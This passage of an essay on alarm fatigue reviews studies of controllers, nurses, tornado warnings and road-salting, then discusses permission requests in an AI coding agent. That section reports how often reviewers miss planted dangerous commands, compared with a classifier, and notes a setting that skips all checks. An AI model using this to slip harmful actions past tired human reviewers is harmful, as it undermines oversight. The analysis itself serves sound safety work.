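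They describe the checking at low PPVs as excessive, and by the experiment's own scoring it was so only in the lowest group. With a PPV of 10 percent, about 42 containers in 100 set off the alarm and four of those were bad. Checking all 42 rather than ignoring them would have turned four wrong decisions into right ones, a gain of 16 points. Across the three groups with the lowest PPVs, participants placed about 14 fewer orders than in the first experiment, which cost about 21 points. So checking everything was probably a small loss at 10 percent. At 30 percent, though, about 14 of the alarms were real, and checking them all was worth about 58 points. (The comparison is rough, since the two experiments had different participants.)

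The third experiment made checking harder by having its 60 participants inspect two measurements for each container, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern across PPVs barely changed, and only three participants ignored more than 80 percent of alarms.

The fourth experiment, with another 60 participants, added a third task instead. They had to exchange coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order, which took at least 40 seconds each time. This brought back the cry-wolf effect. Most people still checked at PPVs of 30 and 50 percent, but at 10 percent they went back to ignoring most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 percent. At 70 percent they now usually answered without checking.

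| Experiment | Checking an alarm | Usual response at a PPV of 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | impossible | ignore | answer some | answer |
| Second | about 8 seconds | check | check | answer |
| Third | about 14 seconds | check | check | answer |
| Fourth | possible, with a third task to do | ignore | check | answer |

Adding a task had a large effect, but nearly doubling the time a check took had surprisingly little, perhaps because people in the third experiment had time to spare. Either way, the results suggest that reviewers who can easily verify alarms will keep doing so at a low PPV, as long as other work isn't piling up. Consistent with this, Bliss and Dunn found in 2000 that a heavier workload made the cry-wolf effect stronger.

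### Whether false alarms also undermine silence

Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming there is no hazard while it is silent. He expected different errors to reduce each one. Many false alarms would make people stop responding immediately when the alarm sounds, but would give them no reason to doubt it when it is silent. Missed hazards would make people start checking for hazards while the alarm is silent, but they would still respond immediately when it sounds.

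If that is right, lowering a threshold has an advantage as well as a drawback. Wickens and Colcombe describe this in the cockpit in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. An alarm with a low threshold rarely misses, so a pilot can ignore the traffic display and concentrate on flying until the alarm sounds. They had student pilots keep a cursor steady, as a stand-in for flying, while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In a run of 80 aircraft, the alarm made ten misses and ten false alarms with a high threshold, and four misses and 16 false alarms with a low one. The low threshold reduced compliance but improved the pilots' steering and their accuracy in spotting conflicts.

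But more than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on a collision course. The PPV was therefore 78 percent with the high threshold and 72 percent with the low one, and pilots had little reason to lose patience. The low threshold would have been much more of a nuisance if collision courses had been rarer.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested Meyer's claim more directly by giving different people opposite kinds of bad alarm. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half the trials, the gauge failed by going outside its safe range, and they had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure.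 The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. All participants knew which kind of alarm they had.

| Alarm | Separation (d′) between failures and normal trials in people's responses | Time to report a failure that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, without an alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |
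| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |

The results supported half of Meyer's claim. People whose alarm often missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as people with a perfect alarm, so misses did not reduce compliance. They also kept watching the gauge themselves, and accepted the alarm's silence in only 5 percent of the failures it missed.

The other half did not. Students with many false alarms could have ignored the gauge completely while the alarm was silent, because the alarm never missed a failure. But they steered worse during those silences than students with a perfect alarm or no alarm at all. False alarms had apparently weakened reliance as well as compliance. These students also detected failures less accurately than those with no alarm.

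Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. The alarm may have been distracting, because it sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may give people a general impression that the system is faulty. Or people may have been looking at the gauge early to judge the next alarm more quickly. If so, the poor steering was a reasonable response to an experiment in which an alarm was nearly always about to sound. The groups were also small, with about eight people each.

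Other results conflict with this. Manzey and colleagues cite Rice (2009) and a 2013 paper that Meyer co-wrote as further evidence that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance. Their own four experiments showed no such effect. People's responses to green lights depended on how often green lights were right, regardless of the PPV of red lights. When checking was possible, participants almost never checked green lights that were right 98 percent of the time, but checked about 40 percent of those that were right 93 percent of the time. In the group with the most trustworthy green lights, 90 percent of red lights were false.

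That experiment didn't separate the effects of false alarms from those of misses, however. Raising the share of bad containers makes red lights more believable and green lights less so, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses. The benefit of fewer misses could have hidden any harm that false alarms did to reliance. Dixon and colleagues separated the two errors and measured attention continuously through the steering task, so their result is better evidence on this question, despite the small groups. Someone choosing a low threshold shouldn't assume that people will relax when the alarm is silent.

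Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. Compliance without checking rose with the PPV (slope 0.74), and reliance without checking rose with the share of silences that were correct (slope 0.89). If these are ordinary regression slopes, a fall of 10 percentage points in the PPV goes with a fall of about 7 points in compliance. People checked more as the alarm became less reliable. The slope was steeper for silences (−0.90) than for alarms (−0.52), though chance could plausibly explain that difference (p = 0.08).

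These slopes are useful for a first estimate of the cry-wolf effect, but like the averages in the Berlin experiment, they don't show how individuals differ. A slope of 0.74 could mean that each person answers a few fewer alarms, or that a few people stop answering altogether. In Schuler's own experiment, participants who received feedback after each trial gradually moved toward the strategy he had calculated to be best.

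### False alarms that make sense

In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) tested whether drivers care why a false alarm occurs. They had 64 people drive in a simulator for about 27 minutes, with either no collision warning or one of three warning systems. The accurate system sounded only at the five events that required the driver to brake or swerve. The other two also sounded at these events but each gave 12 more warnings, so their PPV was 29 percent.

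The two systems differed in when their 12 extra warnings came. In one, the warnings accompanied something visible that turned out to be harmless, such as a parked car shifting position or a truck drifting briefly into the lane. Lees and Lee call these "unnecessary alarms". In the other, the warnings came well before or after such events, so they seemed random to the driver. Lees and Lee call only these "false alarms", although both kinds are false alarms in the usual sense.

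Drivers braked at 82 percent of the unnecessary warnings and 35 percent of the random ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the warnings, because the unnecessary ones came when there was something on the road to brake for. The later, dangerous events are a fairer test, because both groups got a warning at the same moment. In those events, drivers who had received unnecessary warnings braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had received random warnings slowed down less and swerved more.

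On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 for the system with unnecessary warnings, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the one with random warnings. Drivers who could see what had set off a warning seem to have learned what the system was watching for. So people can comply much more with one alarm than with another that has the same PPV.

In the study's last event, a parked car suddenly pulled out, leaving drivers little time, and the type of warning made no measurable difference to how they responded. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly among the groups, so there's no sign that the differences in braking affected safety. Half of the drivers also had to search for phrases on a touch screen, and for them any warning system was better than none. Even those with random warnings took their foot off the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers without a system.

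### Missing what is rarely there

Even people who examine every case carefully can miss hazards, and they miss a larger share of them when hazards are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported this prevalence effect in 2005 in experiments on visual search, where people look for a target among other objects.

Signal detection theory suggests a reason. A person searching an image also has a threshold, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. As targets get rarer, a doubtful shape is more likely to be nothing, so the searcher makes fewer mistakes by dismissing it. Under the bell-curve model, a searcher with a separation of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should catch 84 percent of targets when half the images contain one, 46 percent when one in ten does, and 10 percent when one in a hundred does. A searcher could therefore miss most rare targets without any lapse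 in attention.

This matters for alarms because the person reviewing them is also searching, and the PPV is the prevalence of real cases among the alarms. A person reviewing the hypothetical AI company's flags is still looking for something rare.

Sawyer found a similar effect in people looking for malicious emails. They became faster and more accurate as attacks became more common (described in Roden, 2019, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*).

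Roden, who worked as a security analyst at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, ran a simulation there. He showed people 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone seems to log in from two distant places too quickly, such as Seattle and New York within half an hour. Participants had to dismiss each alert or pass it to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, and the other saw two real and 48 false. He calls 50 and 96 percent the false alarm rates, but they are the shares of alerts that were false, so the PPVs were 50 and 4 percent.

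The group with mostly false alerts caught nearly 100 percent of the real ones, compared with about 90 percent in the other group, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Roden suggests that seeing many false alarms teaches people what normal activity looks like, so an attack stands out. But his result is too weak to count against the prevalence effect, because each person in that group saw only two real alerts, and one was a worst case that he had designed to be obvious.

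The groups differed more clearly in speed, with the 50 percent PPV group finishing in 39 percent less time. A far larger share of the alerts that group passed on were also real, but this follows mostly from the base rate, because the two groups were about equally good at dismissing false alerts and the other group had nearly twice as many to dismiss.

Roden designed the simulation to represent the work of security analysts, but his participants were mostly students from two university courses. He classed 38 of the 52 he recruited as novices, and only two had relevant experience in cybersecurity.

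### How far the laboratory results carry

Most participants were students who worked for about an hour and risked a few euros or dollars. Real hazards were also far more common than in most jobs. The lowest PPV in the Berlin experiments was 10 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for the hypothetical classifier. Getty and colleagues saw slow responses at a PPV of 25 percent, but none of these experiments shows what happens after months at 1 percent. In the driving simulator, the drivers who got the most warnings heard 17 in about 16 miles, whereas a road test that Lees and Lee cite recorded about one per 100 miles.

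The differences between these experiments and a real plant don't all bias the results in the same direction. Manzey and colleagues point out that in their experiments a missed hazard had no worse consequences than a false alarm, which probably made people more willing to ignore alarms than they would be in a real plant. But answering an alarm took only a click. In a real plant it can mean a walk across the site or a shutdown, so they suspect they overestimated how often people would act on alarms without checking, even at high PPVs. Checking an alarm in the experiments also always gave the right answer, but a real operator may look into an alarm and still be unsure.

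Participants in these experiments also got unusually good feedback. Manzey's participants heard a buzzer after every wrong decision during practice, and the screen in the Illinois experiment flashed green or red after every trial. Someone who ignores an alarm at work may never find out whether it was real, and if nothing bad happens, may conclude that ignoring it was right. Researchers have to follow working operators, over many more alarms than students would respond to in an experiment, to see whether compliance falls further under those conditions.

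## Whether false alarms wear down response in real work

The cry-wolf effect could be stronger or weaker outside the laboratory, because air traffic controllers, nurses and householders deal with alarms for years and usually know something about the hazard. Researchers who study real alarms usually compare places, times or people that happened to have many false alarms with others that had few. Any other difference between the groups can look like an effect of false alarms or hide one.

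### Air traffic controllers

American air traffic control computers show a "conflict alert" when they project that two planes will soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. The tracks showed whether a conflict was coming, whether a plane changed course, and how long the change took. About 47 percent of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, true alerts were no more likely to go unanswered or be answered late, and planes were no more likely to come too close together.

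The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), covers 495 alerts, of which 45 percent were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. Centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones, and ignoring false alerts is what controllers should do.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the result to what controllers do before the alert. Controllers watch the planes on radar themselves, and they often changed a plane's course before the computer raised an alarm. A controller who has already seen the conflict takes the alert as confirmation, and one who has already decided that the planes will pass safely can easily dismiss a false alert, so neither has to decide how far to trust the alert.

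Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found the same habit in a study inside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. FAA managers had asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings from 5 en-route facilities, which handle planes between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle planes near them. Controllers made no response to 62 percent of the en-route alerts and 44 percent of the terminal ones. When they responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. About a third of the alerts ended so quickly that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had gone away by itself.

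None of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep aircraft properly separated. That is reassuring but limited evidence, because the sample contains between 267 and 376 unanswered conflict alerts. Even if they were a random sample, 267 alerts without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 percent, which would mean many errors across a national system.

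Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were a nuisance, nearly twice the share that Wickens and colleagues counted as false. The difference comes mostly from the definitions. Wickens and colleagues asked whether an alert was true, while Allendoerfer's FAA team asked whether it gave the controller useful information. If two planes are on course to come too close and the controller has already told one of them to turn, an alert is correct but no longer useful. The nuisance figure is probably the better guide to how people will treat an alarm, because a correct alarm is no more useful than a false one to someone who has already handled the problem.

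The two teams recommended opposite things. The FAA team wanted the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, partly because they might desensitize controllers. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's algorithm. On desensitization the second team has the better evidence, because it compared facilities and looked for the effect. (The two studies may share data, since both used five en-route facilities and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.)

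Still, this result may not generalize. A comparison of five centers can detect only a strong relationship. At least 42 percent of the alerts were true at every center, which is a high PPV for a rare hazard, and the Berlin volunteers who could check alarms also kept checking them at a PPV of 50 percent. Conflict alerts can have a much lower PPV. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that expert reviewers classed 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months in upper airspace over West Africa as false, a PPV of about 0.6 percent.

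In the journal version, Wickens and colleagues also reported that controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less when the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualize. Controllers most need alerts for these conflicts, and the researchers suggested modifying the system to handle them.

### Nurses and patient monitors

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen or blood pressure goes outside set limits. Hospital staff call the wearing down of response to these alarms "alarm fatigue". Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, looked for it at a children's hospital by placing up to six small cameras in each patient's room. The recordings covered 36 nurses, 210 hours and 5,070 alarms, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half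 on a general ward.

The researchers classed alarms as valid or actionable instead of true or false. An alarm was valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. For example, an alarm would be valid but not actionable if a child's heart rate briefly passed the limit and nobody needed to respond. In intensive care, 76 percent of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid, but only 13 percent were actionable. On the ward, 39 percent were valid and 1 percent were actionable.

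The researchers studied alarms that could have signaled a life-threatening problem and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each one, they measured the time until the nurse entered or looked through a window or door, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half, three-quarters and nine-tenths of the alarms.

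| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Alarms timed | Half answered | Three-quarters answered | Nine-tenths answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 |
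| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, every column gets worse as the number of alarms rises. On the ward, the noisiest group has the shortest median response time of the three, but the harm shows in its slowest responses, with a quarter of alarms waiting almost an hour or longer. A statistical model fitted to the same data estimated the typical response time in intensive care at 2.8 minutes after few alarms and 8.5 after many, and on the ward at 7.7 and 15.6. The differences between the middle and noisiest groups could be due to chance.

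Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain these results, but they don't claim that it does. Their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. For example, a nurse who responds slowly because another patient needs her may also be caring for a restless child whose monitor sounds constantly. One of their tests compared response times within each nurse's own alarms, so the results can't be explained just by slower nurses having patients with more alarms.

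Another explanation is that repeated alarms give the nurse information. If she has been into a room three times in an hour and found a healthy baby kicking off the sensor, she has good reason to think the fourth alarm is false too. She might then respond more slowly to that baby but still hurry to the next room. The study counted earlier alarms only from the same patient, so its results can't separate this explanation from a general dulling of attention. The researchers suspected that nurses would also respond faster after a real emergency, but there were too few emergencies to test this.

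The nurses knew that cameras were recording them for a study of alarms, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster. The researchers had deliberately approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, so the sample can't show how common such rates are. They cite one earlier study with a similar finding, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, in which nurses on an adult surgical unit responded more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms.

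In a larger 2017 video study by Bonafide's group, the average response took more than 10 minutes and fewer than 1 percent of alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US health agency. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response also depended on how long the nurse had been working, how serious the child's condition was, how many patients each nurse had, and physical and mental fatigue. Some of these factors may be more common when alarm rates are high, so an unadjusted comparison like the one from 2015 probably mixes their effects with those of false alarms.

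Most monitor alarms stop long before ten minutes have passed. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). If a nurse waits a little before getting up, many of these stop by themselves. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care. A nurse with four patients at that upper figure would hear about 25 alarms an hour, and could do little else if she walked to each one.

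Waiting also delays the response to the rare real alarm, unless the nurse can tell which one it is. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses usually couldn't. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but not what had set off the alarm. No technicians were watching the alarms centrally.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US National Weather Service tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody confirms a tornado at the warned place and time. Meteorologists call this share the "false alarm ratio". It equals 1 minus the PPV and is different from the false-alarm rate.

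Casualties are the most important outcome here, and counting them doesn't rely on people remembering how they responded. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in the false alarm ratio across the United States to explain deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, holding constant factors such as the tornado's strength, how often tornadoes occur in the area and how much notice the warning gave. The result held whichever area or period they used to calculate the ratio.

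This is the strongest field evidence for the cry-wolf effect, but it is indirect. Simmons and Sutter observed deaths and inferred that people had ignored warnings. Forecasters may raise more false alarms in areas where tornadoes are hard to see, for example because they are brief or come at night, and residents there would have trouble seeing them too. The regression controls for the differences the researchers could measure, but others may remain.

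They also estimated what would happen if forecasters moved their threshold. A lower threshold saves lives by giving people more notice, but it also produces more false alarms, which lead to more deaths. The two effects were about the same size, so they concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by raising or lowering the threshold.

Forecasters have raised the threshold anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) describes a "higher threshold for warning" that reduced false alarms but led to more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. "Our skill hasn't changed," one expert told the newspaper, which in signal detection theory means that the separation stayed the same. Simmons saw merit in the change.

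In 2016, Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), they matched the answers with five years of warnings in each person's county. On average, respondents thought that 39 percent of local warnings were false, while the actual average for their counties was about 87 percent. The correlation between respondents' estimates and their county's actual ratio was almost exactly zero.

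The county's actual false alarm ratio also did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies. The ratio people perceived did, but in the opposite direction from the cry-wolf effect. For each extra percentage point of warnings that someone believed to be false, the odds that they reported taking action were about 1 percent higher. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown, and advised forecasters who are undecided about a warning to issue it.

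The odd result about perceived false alarms does not show that false alarms help. People who follow the weather closely probably notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. Respondents also answered from memory, and may have described themselves as more prudent than they were. When Lim and colleagues asked what people would do after a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

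The finding about actual false alarm ratios is more useful, though the measure was crude. The average respondent's county had received about 13 warnings in five years, and nearly a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so few warnings, two counties with quite different long-term records could easily have the same ratio, and this noise makes a real relationship harder to find. Even ignoring the noise, the standard errors that Lim and colleagues report are consistent with anything from an 8 percent fall to a 23 percent rise in the odds of acting when the ratio rises by one standard deviation. That range rules out a collapse in response but not a modest cry-wolf effect.

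Other surveys have had mixed results. According to Lim and colleagues, Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, and a 2017 survey of Nebraska undergraduates linked perceived false alarms to less sheltering. But Lindell and colleagues found no significant relationship in 2016.

It is unclear how a false alarm ratio could change what people do if they don't know what it is. In the Berlin experiments, people estimated the PPV fairly well, and their estimates predicted their responses. Trainor and colleagues found that the actual ratio predicted behavior even though, like Lim and colleagues, they found no link between that ratio and people's estimates of it. A few wasted trips to the basement may change a person's habits without changing the number they would give in a survey. Or the ratio may be correlated with something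 else about the place that affects behavior. The surveys don't show which explanation is right. I expect that false alarms do reduce sheltering, but by less than the casualty figures suggest.

An experiment can control the false-alarm ratio. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants played a road company manager deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000. A decision aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which differed between groups. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

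| Threshold (chance of freezing) | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 |

Decisions were worse when false alarms were very common or very rare, and slightly lowering the share of false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. The table may explain why raising the threshold was a poor remedy. Cutting the share of false alarms from 68 to 53 percent meant giving no warning on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so even a player who followed every recommendation would have done badly. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the cry-wolf effect among the 354 participants as significant but moderate. Telling people the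 probability of freezing along with the advice improved their compliance and their decisions.

### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on someone's computer. Many agents ask for permission before they act. These requests work as alarms with a very low threshold, because they appear for whole classes of action even when there is no sign of danger.

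Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Early in 2026 users were approving 93 percent of the requests, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported from Anthropic's data. By August they were approving 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

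A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic itself notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Let b be the share of requests that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless ones that the user refuses. Then:

approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − h)

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and nothing else approves 99.9 percent, and one who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100 percent. The actual 97 percent is lower than either, presumably because users also refuse harmless commands that they don't want. The approval rate depends almost entirely on b and f, and hardly at all on h, the quantity that matters for safety. A rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that users became careless, that the agent made fewer unwanted requests,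 or that the people who disliked its requests most had switched them off.

To measure h, an experimenter has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic ran such a test, and the software vendor Hyrax reported the results. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. A classifier reviewing the same commands blocked 937, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

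The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the cry-wolf effect and is much better evidence for it than the approval rate. But people already missed 83 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, so reducing the number of requests won't solve the problem by itself. They may have arrived with a habit of approving requests, or they may not have recognized the commands as dangerous. Working out what a shell command would destroy takes knowledge and time, and the prevalence effect makes rare dangers easier to miss.

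This result calls for some caution because the company selling the product ran the test, and testers may have cared less about the computer in front of them than about their own. The 89 percent figure is also only a hit rate, and a classifier that blocked nearly everything would score even higher, so a fair comparison also needs both reviewers' false-alarm rates.

Hyrax adds that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, since a plan comes up once and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because users can reject a plan for solving the wrong problem, and such plans are far more common than commands that would do damage.

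According to Anthropic's engineers, users could already avoid permission requests in two ways. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that prevents dangerous actions but must be set up again for each new capability, or turn on a setting that skips all permission checks, which the engineers call unsafe in most situations. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before it runs and the user sees far fewer requests. Auto mode became generally available in July and became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, while enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud platforms still had to choose it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

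Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that adopters in team and enterprise accounts submitted about 25 percent more code changes, though these adopters may already have been the heaviest users. Still, removing an interruption clearly saves time, and the interruptions had bothered some programmers enough that they turned off every check.

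### What separates these cases

The four alarms differ in so many ways that no statistical comparison could say which difference matters most. Still, there are some likely candidates:

| Alarm | What else the person can see | What acting on a real alarm takes | How the person learns whether it was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Both planes on radar | An instruction to a pilot | The planes' paths over the next few minutes |
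| Ward monitor | A room number on a phone | A walk to the room | The child and the monitor, on arrival |
| Tornado warning | The sky, broadcasts, neighbors | Taking shelter, perhaps at night | Local news, if a tornado struck |
| Permission request | The text of the command | Understanding the command and refusing it | Often nothing, unless damage shows |

Independent information has the best support, because there is evidence for it within a single job. Controllers did well overall but less well on conflicts that were hard to see for themselves. An operator with another view of the hazard can reject false alarms individually instead of discounting every alarm. This works only if the second view is good enough, and a programmer who sees the whole command may still not understand it.

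The time a check takes also matters. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, adding a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect, and a nurse with four patients always has other work to do. Shortening the check, for example by putting the heart rate in the text message, should help most where people are busiest.

The effort of responding matters, but so does which response is easiest. Ignoring a monitor and approving a command are the easy responses, and they are also the ones that let harm through. Air traffic controllers face this problem less because changing a plane's course is a routine part of their work.

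Feedback affects what people learn from ignoring an alarm. A nurse who arrives late and finds the child asleep concludes that the delay was harmless, and she is usually right. A programmer who approves a command that secretly copies a password wrongly concludes that approving it was harmless, because the copying is hidden.

### Signs that people are ignoring an alarm

An organization can track four things, each of which misleads when taken alone.

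The share of alarms answered is the simplest measure to collect, but it needs to be split into real and false alarms, because a falling share may only mean that staff have become better at recognizing the false ones. The FAA's controllers left 62 percent of en-route conflict alerts unanswered without a recorded error. Wickens and colleagues could draw conclusions about the cry-wolf effect only because they had separated the true alerts from the rest.

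How long people take to respond is often more revealing than whether they respond, since they may slow down long before they stop. The median alone can hide long delays. In Bonafide and colleagues' ward data, half of the alarms in the noisiest group got a response within 8.3 minutes, which looks better than the quiet group's median, but a quarter waited 57.6 minutes or more. It also helps to compare delays after few recent alarms with delays after many, and to record how busy the responder was.

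An override is anything a person does to make an alarm go away. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, counted silencing an alarm or switching it off without investigating as ineffective responses, along with delaying and ignoring. The share of ineffective responses fell from 61 percent to 53 percent after the hospital staff received a manual on handling alarms. A setting that skips all permission checks is also an override, and the number of people who turn it on is a better sign of trouble than the approval rate among those who don't. People who switch off an alarm no longer appear in its response figures, so the figures can improve as more people give up.

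When real hazards are rare, the only direct way to measure how often people catch them is to plant cases known to be dangerous in the ordinary stream and count how many the staff stop, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 commands. The number of planted cases has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 14 of 100, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent. A good chance of detecting a fall from 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent later would require about 100 cases at each stage.

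Planting too many test cases changes the reviewer behavior they are meant to measure. The hypothetical AI company's reviewers receive about 10,090 flags a day, of which 90 are real. Adding 100 planted cases a day would about double the share of harmful flags, from 0.9 to 1.9 percent, and reviewers who see harm twice as often will probably look harder. The planted cases also have to be as difficult as real ones, or they will show only that reviewers can spot obvious harm. Revealing the planted cases afterwards gives reviewers feedback that their ordinary work lacks. Learning that they let one through gives them a reason to slow down, which an approval rate would not.

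## Choosing the threshold from costs and expected response

An organization can work out where to set the threshold if it has estimated the base rate and has some idea of how its staff respond to alarms. The usual method weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. It assumes that somebody acts on every alarm, so it needs adjusting where staff don't act on some of them.

### The cost-based rule

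Suppose a detector has just scored one case, and the probability of a hazard at that score is P. If the alarm sounds and the case is harmless, the organization pays the cost of a false alarm. If the alarm stays silent and the hazard is real, it pays the cost of a miss. Sounding the alarm is the cheaper choice, on average, when

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

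Most detectors produce a score instead of a probability, so the rule needs one more step. The odds of a hazard at a given score are the odds before the scan multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that score comes from a hazard than from a harmless case. In the picture of the two humps, it is the height of the hazard hump at that point divided by the height of the harmless one. Putting this into the inequality gives the cost-based rule, which is to sound the alarm when

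likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The threshold is higher when the hazard is rare, because the first factor is large, and lower when a miss is costly, because the second factor is small.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of signal detection theory. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, so "the cost of a miss" means how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to catch it. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, for example, a miss was $4,000 worse than a hit and a false alarm cost $1,000. The rule therefore puts the threshold at a 20 percent chance of freezing.

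The likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so someone who has measured the curve can find the best threshold without assuming the humps are bell curves.

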